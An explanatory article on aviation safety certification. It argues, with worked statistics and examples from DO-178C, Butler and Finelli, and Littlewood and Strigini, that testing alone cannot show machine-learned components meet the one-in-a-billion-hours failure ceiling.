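# Why conventional testing cannot establish the safety of machine-learned components

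## What does aviation require, and what does testing code show?

Engineers build a machine-learned component by training it on examples, rather than by writing rules for it to follow as they do for a conventional component. Aircraft makers would like to use learned components, especially neural networks, for tasks that are hard to write rules for, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Before such a component can fly on a passenger aircraft, its maker must convince an aviation authority that it is safe. Conventional testing, which runs a component on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the right answers, cannot supply the evidence that the authorities ask for.

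Authorities want the worst failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody has demonstrated a rate that low by testing alone, for either ordinary software or machine-learned components. Aircraft still use ordinary software because engineers can link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and reviewers can follow those links in both directions. Machine-learned components have few of these links. *Technical Discipline*, a short July 2024 notice on machine learning from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

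### Where one in a billion comes from

The rules for large passenger aircraft apply their limits to failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, defines a failure condition as a condition that affects the aircraft, its occupants or other people and is caused by one or more failures or errors. Losing all pitch control is a failure condition, while a cracked solder joint in one flight computer is a failure that may or may not lead to a failure condition.

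The guidance sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counterpart, AMC 25.1309, is among the provisions that follow EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Its 2021 wording uses the same classes and limits.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Assurance level |
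|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew; crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

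The ceilings are approximate. For the two strictest classes, the FAA is willing to treat a calculated value within a factor of three of the limit as "on the order of" that limit.

The billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority reckoned that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. A new design ought to do no worse, so all the system-caused catastrophes on one aircraft type together received a ceiling of one in ten million flight hours. Checking a design against that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft numerically and adding up the results, which the authority found impractical. It assumed a hundred catastrophic failure conditions instead and gave each an equal share:

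10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA says the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the scheme in September 1982 and has kept the numbers since, because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable.

A thousand aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulate 60 million flight hours. At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a given catastrophic failure condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times in the life of the whole fleet. This fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody anticipates the condition ever occurring on any aircraft of the type. If the aircraft had a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the same fleet should expect six catastrophes. The FAA warns against reading the figures that way. It says they are aids for judging causes that statistics can describe, and do not represent its goals or expectations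 for accident rates. The rules also forbid any single failure from leading to a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

Nobody observes a rate this low directly, even for hardware. Suppose a catastrophe requires a primary part to fail in flight after its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the primary part fails once in a million flight hours, and inspections keep the chance that the backup has already failed down to one in a thousand, the catastrophe rate is one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate both probabilities from ordinary records, then multiply them on the assumption that the two failures are independent. The target therefore applies to the aircraft's failure condition, and individual parts can fail far more often than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

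### A level in place of a probability

That multiplication does not work for software, because code does not wear out or crack. A faulty line is present on every aircraft in the fleet from the day of delivery, and it does harm whenever it receives the inputs that trigger it. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, and it may cause a failure.

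Engineers traditionally found development errors in simple equipment through exhaustive testing and direct inspection. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because no one can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may instead use development assurance, which consists of planned activities during specification, design, coding and checking that give adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The authorities expect more of this work when the possible consequences are worse.

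The last column of the table lists the assurance levels, which grade that work. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to the five classes of severity. This match is a starting point, because EASA allows credit for the system's architecture, so a component with an independent partner may receive a lower level than its worst failure condition would suggest. The levels carry no failure rates, so Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The table's failure rates and assurance levels line up because both follow from severity, and nobody has derived one from the other. When safety engineers multiply hardware failure rates, they leave out software errors and rely on the assurance level to address them.

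### A landing-gear warning, from requirement to coverage

DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011, sets out what each level requires of airborne software. The standard centres on traceability. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), each requirement must be linked to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that verify those lines, and the results of the tests. Following these links forwards shows that the code fulfils every requirement, and following them backwards shows that the program contains nothing extra.

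A simple example is a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. An engineer writes the requirement that the horn shall sound when the landing gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 800 feet or the flaps are set for landing. A programmer turns this into a line of code, in effect `if gear_not_locked and (below_800_ft or landing_flaps): sound_horn`, and records which requirement it implements. A reviewer compares the two. A tester then chooses inputs based on the requirement, not the code, and writes down in advance what the horn should do for each. The inputs include heights just above and just below 800 feet, each flap setting, and invalid data such as a negative height reading. A real gear warning might not merit Level A, since pilots have other indications of where the wheels are, but the example assumes Level A because all the steps apply at that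 level.

When the tests have run and passed, a tool reports which parts of the code they exercised. This measure is structural coverage, and it grows stricter with the level. Level C asks that the tests execute every statement. Level B adds that every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The horn's decision has three conditions and therefore eight possible combinations of inputs. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

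| Test | Gear not locked down | Below 800 feet | Landing flaps set | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 1 and 3 only in the height, and tests 3 and 4 only in the flaps. The horn changes within each pair. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests and testing every combination takes 1,024.

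Test 1 alone would satisfy Level C, and tests 1 and 2 together would satisfy Level B. If a programmer had read the flap signal the wrong way round, the code would still pass both tests. Test 3 would catch the mistake, because the horn would go off at altitude with the flaps up.

Code can achieve full coverage and still contain a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer writes an "exclusive or" for the height and the flaps, which is true when exactly one of the two holds. All four tests pass and MC/DC is complete, yet the horn stays silent when the aircraft is low with landing flaps set and its wheels up, which is the case the horn exists for. A sensible tester would include that fifth combination because the requirement covers it, but MC/DC does not require it. Coverage also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the flaps altogether, tests 1 to 3 would fully cover the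 shorter line, and only a test written from the requirement would show the gap. In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson makes the more general point that software is not continuous, so a successful test on one input is no evidence that the software will work on a distinct but similar one. He also calls MC/DC, which the predecessor standard DO-178B already required, extremely costly and says studies have not substantiated its benefits.

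Coverage measurements are most useful when they reveal code that the tests did not run. Suppose the tool reports that the tests never ran a line that mutes the horn when the pilot presses a button. A test may be missing because the tester overlooked a requirement for the button. A requirement may be missing because the programmer knew that pilots would want to mute the horn but nobody had written it down, in which case the engineers must decide whether muting is safe. Or the line may be left over from another aircraft and should be removed. An unexecuted line can reveal these problems only if the tests come from the requirements. Devising an input just to run the line would raise the coverage figure without showing which explanation is correct.

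These tests compare the code with the requirement, so they would not reveal that the horn's requirement is itself faulty. Pilots raise the gear seconds after take-off, well below 800 feet, so the horn would sound on every departure. Development assurance includes a separate duty to check that the requirements are complete and correct, and that check relies on people who know how aircraft fly. When it fails, an aircraft can crash even if its code is faultless. Jackson gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its software had to block reverse thrust in the air, and the requirement expressed "on the ground" as "the wheels are turning". The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway and its wheels did not turn, so the software blocked reverse thrust as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway.

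### Training, weights and the frozen model

A network that finds a runway in a camera image also starts from a requirement, but nobody writes the rule that satisfies it. The network's input is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each point in the image. The first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. Each further layer does the same with the previous layer's results, until the last one produces, for example, the positions of the runway's four corners. The program that does this arithmetic is ordinary code, and engineers can develop it under DO-178C like the gear warning. But whether the network recognises a runway depends on the weights, and there are often millions of them.

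Training sets the weights. Developers collect images in which someone has marked the runway. A training program runs the network on these images, measures how far its answers are from the marks, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Developers hope the network will generalise, meaning that it will perform as well on new images as on the ones it trained on. But a network can also do well on its training images by fitting their accidental details, which practitioners call overfitting, and then do badly on new images.

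To tell the two apart, developers divide the images before training begins. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, describe a three-way split. Developers use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to choose settings such as the network's size. A separate quality or certification team keeps the test set, also called the certification set, and the developers never see it. The fraction of test images that the network gets wrong is then an estimate of its error rate. This estimate applies in service only if the test images represent the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, with places, weather, times of day and kinds of runway in their expected proportions.

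In an illustrative hazard analysis, they rate a failure to detect the runway as major, assign it Level C and allow it once in 10,000 approaches, while they rate an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic and allow it once in a billion approaches. The failure to detect the runway gets the milder rating because the network does not operate the controls and conventional subsystems bound and monitor its output. A network that landed the aircraft unassisted would have to meet the limit for catastrophic failures.

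Developers can freeze a model by permanently fixing its weights after training. Durand and colleagues consider only frozen models that are also deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. They point out that a model that kept adjusting its weights in flight would soon be one that no one had verified. The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned AI" from "learning AI". The designer trains learned AI beforehand, and it undergoes safety assurance before use and stays static in operation. Learning AI keeps changing in service, so "it is not possible to qualify each version" and the assurance would have to address the learning process itself. The FAA regards such assurance as a matter for research and expects that it may require new regulations, for instance on recurrent certification.

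What follows concerns frozen models unless stated otherwise. A manufacturer may still update a frozen model by recording data in service, training the network further on the ground and installing the result, but the FAA requires each new version to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often this can happen.

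## How much testing would show one failure in a billion hours?

The tester of the landing-gear horn chose inputs that were likely to expose a mistake. Such tests find bugs, but they don't measure how often the horn will fail in service. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about tools that search for failures automatically. Whether or not such a tool finds an input that makes a program fail, the result does not show whether the program's failure rate is low enough. To measure a failure rate, a tester has to draw inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in service, and count how often the component fails.

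### Chance in a program that never changes

Chance affects when a program fails, even if the program always gives the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, accept that such a program is either correct or incorrect. But weather, traffic and the pilots' actions determine which inputs arrive and when, so nobody can predict when the program will next receive an input that it handles wrongly.

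The same is true of a frozen model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned component as the long-run share of wrong answers when inputs arrive at the frequencies they have in operation. The arithmetic below applies equally to hand-written code and neural networks because it uses only inputs, outputs and time on test, all of which a tester can see from outside.

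Butler and Finelli start from a program that runs over and over, as flight-control software does, and has the same small probability *p* of failing on each input. The number of failures in *n* inputs then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k* failures in *n* inputs) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When one failure can destroy an aircraft, the case of interest is *k* = 0, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the program handles *K* inputs per hour, it handles *Kt* of them in *t* hours. For a very small *p* and a very large number of inputs, the binomial is almost indistinguishable from an exponential:

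P(no failure in *t* hours) ≈ e^(−λ*t*), where λ = *Kp*

Here λ is the failure rate per hour. A component that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of running for its first 1,000 hours without a failure, and a 5% chance of running for 3,000.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a component runs for *T* hours and never fails. If *T* is short, this is weak evidence, because a poor component can be lucky for a while. If the true failure rate were *r* or worse, the chance of a clean run would be at most e^(−*rT*). A tester who wants confidence *C* that the rate is below *r* needs to push that chance down to 1 − *C*, which gives

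*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, and at 99% it is 4.6. A confidence level of 95% means that a component whose failure rate is *r* or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the equivalent rule that a claim of fewer than 10⁻ˣ failures per hour requires 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10ˣ at 99%.

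The limit for catastrophic failure conditions is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For that limit, the rule gives 3.0 billion and 4.6 billion hours, which the table converts into years.

| | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-free hours needed | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |
| One aircraft flying without pause | 342,000 years | 526,000 years |
| 1,000 aircraft flying without pause | 342 years | 526 years |
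| 1,000 aircraft at the 2025 average for all jets | 1,170 years | 1,800 years |
| Every large commercial jet in the world at its 2025 hours | 38 years | 59 years |

The last two rows use Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which counts 78.3 million flight hours in 2025 and 30,660 jets, an average of about 2,550 hours per jet. The fleet figure includes parked aircraft, so a busy airliner flies more than the average. Even if each flew 4,000 hours a year, 1,000 aircraft would need about 750 years to fly the required hours. Boeing leaves out jets of 60,000 pounds or less, jets built in China or the former Soviet Union, and commercial types in military service.

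Boeing also puts the total since 1959 at 1,969 million hours. If a single component had been on board for all those hours without failing, the record would support the 10⁻⁹ claim with 86% confidence.

The method works well for more modest targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection software, which has to act only when something else goes wrong, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. Showing 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and testers at the British power station Sizewell B ran a campaign of that size. However, the test demands were not statistically representative of real ones, and the experts who weighed all the evidence settled on a weaker claim of 10⁻³.

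### After a failure

A test of three billion hours may well contain a failure. If the testers continue without changing the component, they can still reach the same confidence with more hours. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in *T* hours at rate *r* is e^(−*rT*) × (1 + *rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is 4.7. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, that is 4.7 billion hours of testing in total.

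| Failures during the test | Hours needed at 95% | Hours needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 1 | 4.7 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 2 | 6.3 billion | 8.4 billion |

One failure adds 1.7 billion hours to the testing needed for 95% confidence, or about 22 years of flying by the world fleet. The testers must also decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they plan for none, see one, and then extend the run to 4.7 billion hours, a component exactly at the limit passes about one time in thirteen instead of one in twenty.

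In practice nobody would leave a known catastrophic fault in place, and repairing it adds far more than 1.7 billion hours of testing. Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the hours since the last fix, because there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, apply this to any change unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. Fixing a fault found after 2.9 billion hours would then reset the count to zero. The usual repair for a neural network is further training, which can change many weights at once, so it is hard to see how anyone could justify keeping the earlier data.

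A component also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, it has a one in twenty chance of completing the three billion hours without a failure. With a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the chance is about three in four.

### A target per ten-hour mission

Butler and Finelli's figures are larger than these, mainly because they set a stricter target. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is a tenth of the aviation ceiling. Langley's researchers had used a ten-hour flight as the unit for some time. In *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, Dunham and Lauterbach (1988) call the Langley target an informal standard and add that nobody had validated any known software to it.

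At a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected time to the first failure for different numbers of units tested in parallel. The last column below converts their result to the aviation ceiling.

| Units on test | Expected wait, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission | In years | In years, for 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours | 1,141,550 | 114,155 |
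| 10 | 10⁹ hours | 114,155 | 11,415 |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours | 11,415 | 1,142 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours | 114 | 11 |

They consider more than ten units unrealistic for expensive fault-tolerant systems. And the wait for one failure is a minimum, since one failure tells a tester very little. In their appendix they suppose that the tester wants to distinguish a good system, with a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, from one that is ten times worse. If the test stops at the first failure and rejects good systems only 5% of the time, it accepts the bad ones more than half the time. Cutting that to about 1% means waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units. (The match with the 342 years for 1,000 aircraft is a coincidence: the target is ten times stricter and there are ten times as many units.)

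Flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs per second. At ten per second a ten-hour mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the program may fail on each with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / 360,000 = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵

If a runway-finding network processed ten images per second and every error was catastrophic, it could get no more than one image in 36 trillion wrong to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. That is an error rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

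Butler and Finelli accept that testing can succeed for a system that rarely receives inputs and runs faster than real time on the ground, but they do not count flight control among such systems. They also argue that voting between separately written versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take just as long.

### What an observer believes beforehand

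The calculation so far uses only test results. Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it, so could that knowledge replace most of the test hours? *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addresses this question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in.

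They describe the prior by two numbers, *a* and *b*. These work roughly as if the observer had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. (Formally, the prior is a gamma distribution.) After *t*₀ hours on test without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

[(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ

Littlewood and Strigini represent an observer with no prior opinion by giving every possible failure rate equal weight, which corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The formula then reduces to *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* = *t*₀. A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Showing an even chance of surviving a further billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

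The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies a total of 60 million hours in its lifetime. After a 10,000-hour test without failure, the formula gives a chance of about one in 6,000 that the fleet never meets the failure. Raising that chance to 19 in 20 would take 1.14 billion hours of testing without failure. The formula assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before testing, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is rather unrealistic. But it agrees exactly with the earlier method, again requiring 3.0 billion hours for 95% certainty that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

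An observer who starts out more optimistic needs less testing, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini consider a much easier requirement, a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and work out which prior beliefs would make 1,000 failure-free hours of testing sufficient. One of these priors gives the component a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins, and another gives it 49.9%, so the test adds about four percentage points in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

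For one failure in a billion hours, the prior would have to contain nearly all the confidence that the observer hopes to end up with, and it would need evidence of its own. The obvious evidence is the development method's track record. Suppose a method has produced *n* systems and every one has met its reliability target. An observer who started with no opinion of the method should put the chance that the next system also succeeds at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, and reaching 95% takes eighteen. But somebody must already have watched a system for billions of hours before it can count as even one success at 10⁻⁹. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

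Assessors who cannot defend a full prior can give a partial description of their beliefs instead. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) presents a technique that updates every prior fitting that description and reports the worst result. This protects against a prior that is too optimistic in the parts nobody thought about, but it cannot make up for missing evidence.

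The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say this is what they had meant, and complain that readers often credited them with a universal limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Twenty years on, they still found that some systems had requirements well beyond what testing could show.

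### Counting the hours spent debugging

Developers usually run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the times between successive failures and uses it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. This is appealing because all the hours of debugging count as evidence, instead of only those since the last change.

Butler and Finelli tried the approach on data from *Software reliability* (Nagel and Skrivan, 1982), which reports an experiment that Boeing's computing division carried out for NASA. The experimenters fed random inputs to a program and fixed each error as it appeared. They then put the original errors back and repeated the process many times with fresh inputs, which gave them good estimates of the failure probability after each fix. For one program, that probability fell from 0.98 per input with one bug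 removed to 0.00077 with six removed. The fall was roughly exponential, with each fix reducing the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. *Software Reliability* (Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan, 1984) reports the same pattern in a second group of programs, and Dunham and Lauterbach found it in software for a hypothetical radar-tracking problem.

Butler and Finelli generously assume that this fast progress continues, and they extend the line until it drops below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the requirement for the ten-hour mission. To reach that level, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs per second it would take some 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. If the target were the aviation ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the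 first program would need 22 fixes, and the last bug would take roughly 80,000 years to appear.

These numbers come from extending a line through six points by more than eleven powers of ten, so they are hardly forecasts. They show that the model does not help even if it is right.

Littlewood and Strigini find a law of diminishing returns in all the failure data they have studied. In one command-and-control system, the developers had tested for 6,380 seconds by the 40th failure, and the model's estimate of the mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 seconds, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

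Finding and fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because bugs differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Testing finds the frequent ones early, and removing them improves reliability a lot. The rest take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood reproduces figures that an IBM researcher, Edward Adams, published in 1984 for nine software products. In each product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. About 1% or fewer were in the class that caused failures most often.

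In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derive a worst-case failure rate instead of fitting a trend. If a program starts with *N* faults, its expected failure rate after *t* hours of use and repair is at most *N* / (e*t*), where e is about 2.718. A fault with rate λ has probability e^(−λ*t*) of remaining undetected after *t* hours, so it contributes λe^(−λ*t*) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is small for a very frequent fault, which has almost certainly been found, and for a very rare one, which seldom causes a failure. It is largest at λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*). A program with a single fault would need 368 million hours to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, and one with ten faults would need 3.7 billion.

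Growth models also commonly assume that every fix works. This assumption can easily fail, even in a laboratory. In Dunham and Lauterbach's experiment, one program had a list of 20 faults with a fix for each, and three of the fixes turned out to be for faults that did not exist. Littlewood considers the chance that the last fix was bad the most serious objection to using these models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target.

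### Which way the assumptions err

The figure of three billion hours assumes that the failure rate is constant, that test inputs match those in service, and that testers notice every failure. Critics of software failure rates, such as Daniels and Tudor, mostly dispute the constant rate. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. A copy started on 1 March 2016 runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on the leap day in 2020. A thousand copies would by then have logged 35 million failure-free hours, enough to claim at 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in 11 million hours, and all thousand would fail on the same day. Pooling hours across a fleet hides failures that depend on the date or on how long a unit has been running. For example, running a million copies for an hour each does not test what happens in the second hour. In such cases the bound is too optimistic,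 and Butler and Finelli point out that a rate that changes during the mission would take even more testing to establish.

A varying failure rate can also make the bound too cautious. Littlewood and Strigini note that flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, and suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. The hourly rate from a test will be too high if the test flights are shorter than those in service, and too low if they are longer.

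Test inputs that are harder than those in service can also make a component look worse than it is, and easier ones can make it look better. The dangerous errors come from conditions that nobody thought to include. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions of inputs must be identical, because one rare difference can be enough to mislead. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The combination never appears in the operating records but occurs now and then in the new application, and each time the software stops doing its job. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. When the difference between test and service is known, Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability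 of failure per demand*, offer a way to recalculate the bound for systems that act on demand. Their method does not help with a dependence that nobody has noticed.

Missed failures make the estimated failure rate too low, and false alarms make it too high. To catch failures, testers need an independent source of correct answers. Nagel and Skrivan compared each output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. Dunham and Lauterbach compared three new versions with one another and with a well-tested fourth, so they could miss a failure only when all four versions made the same mistake. At ten inputs per second, a test of three billion hours produces about 100 trillion answers, and the check would have to catch every failure among them.

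## If testing cannot show this for code, why is code certified?

Airliners fly with Level A software that nobody has tested for three billion hours. Authorities approve it because its developers have met the objectives of DO-178C, which concern how carefully the developers checked the code, not how often it fails. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, count 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, sees a conundrum here. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer, but the standard requires more evidence of correctness, and it is not obvious why that evidence should make anyone expect fewer failures.

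### The chance that there is no fault

Bertolino and Strigini (1998) report in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that, in their experience, people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra verification step as a way to raise the probability that the software has no dangerous defects, rather than as a way to lower its failure rate. This probability, *P*, can be used in a risk calculation.

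"Fault-free" here means containing no fault that could ever cause the failure in question, so flight-control software can be fault-free despite a misspelt label on a maintenance screen. A wrong requirement counts as a fault because Rushby judges software against the requirements that engineers should have written. The A320 software at Warsaw was therefore not fault-free, even though it met its written requirements.

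Suppose the software faces *n* independent demands, such as flights. If it is fault-free, it survives them all. If it has a fault that makes it fail with probability *q* on each demand, it survives with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

chance of no failure in *n* demands = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

As *n* grows, (1 − *q*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, but *P* does not change. The chance of survival therefore never falls below *P*, however long the fleet flies and however large *q* is.

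If a fleet flies 100 million hours in its lifetime and each hour counts as a demand, a component known to fail at exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of never failing. A component with *P* = 0.9 has at least a 90% chance, whatever *q* is. The table compares the two over different periods, assuming that a fault, if there is one, causes a failure once in a million hours.

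| Total flying by the fleet | Known rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour | *P* = 0.9, 10⁻⁶ per hour if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 100 million hours | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 1 billion hours | 36.8% | 90.0% |

The argument is attractive because an engineer who has reviewed a program might sensibly be 90% confident that it has no faults, whereas no review or feasible test could directly support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights. Even if testers could show a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight, the chance of at least one failure would be 30%, compared with at most 10% if *P* = 0.9.

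*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) says that 90% confidence in fault-freeness satisfies the aviation requirement by itself. That is a fair reading of the verbal version, which requires that the failure not be anticipated in the life of the aircraft type, if a 10% chance counts as not anticipating it. But 90% confidence alone does not establish the numerical version, a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Averaged over the fault-free and faulty cases, the failure rate at the start of service is (1 − *P*)*q*, where *P* is the probability that the software is fault-free and *q* is its failure rate if it is not. With *P* = 0.9, this is below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if *q* is below 10⁻⁸.

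The remaining 10% could also include something terrible. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands and says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the system always fails, so the expert has to allow for a failure probability of just over 1% on the next demand. Expensive software has come close to this. The Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with a fault that was certain to destroy it. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that the public would want some evidence about *q* as well.

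### What early service adds

Flight tests and the first months of service can supply that evidence. After *r* demands without a failure, Bayes' rule changes the chance of surviving *n* more to

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*r* + *n*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*r*]

Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case technique from the previous section, with *P* as the only stated belief. They prove that the worst prior puts all the doubt on a single value of *q* that is neither very high nor very low. A program that failed on nearly every demand would have failed already, and one that almost never fails poses little future risk, so the worst fault is one that could plausibly have stayed hidden so far but could still appear soon.

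The answer then depends only on *P* and on how much future flying the assessor wants to cover for each hour or flight already completed. Solving for the worst *q* gives these chances of no failure:

| Future flying ÷ past flying | *P* = 0.5 | *P* = 0.9 | *P* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

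A clean record adds a lot of confidence about a similar period ahead but hardly any about a much longer one, where the probability of surviving without failure falls back towards *P*. Comparing a prior with the worst case can also show that it is less cautious than it looks. Suppose an assessor with *P* = 0.5 assumes that a faulty program is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1, which seems pessimistic because the average is one half. After 1,000 clean demands, this assumption gives a 99.95% chance of surviving 1,000 more, compared with 82.8% in the worst case, and nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption.

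Rushby and colleagues use this result to explain how an airliner can enter service. They estimate that an airliner makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by 2014. The tests provide almost no evidence about safety over a period that long. But at certification, the authority only needs confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues call this process "bootstrapping".

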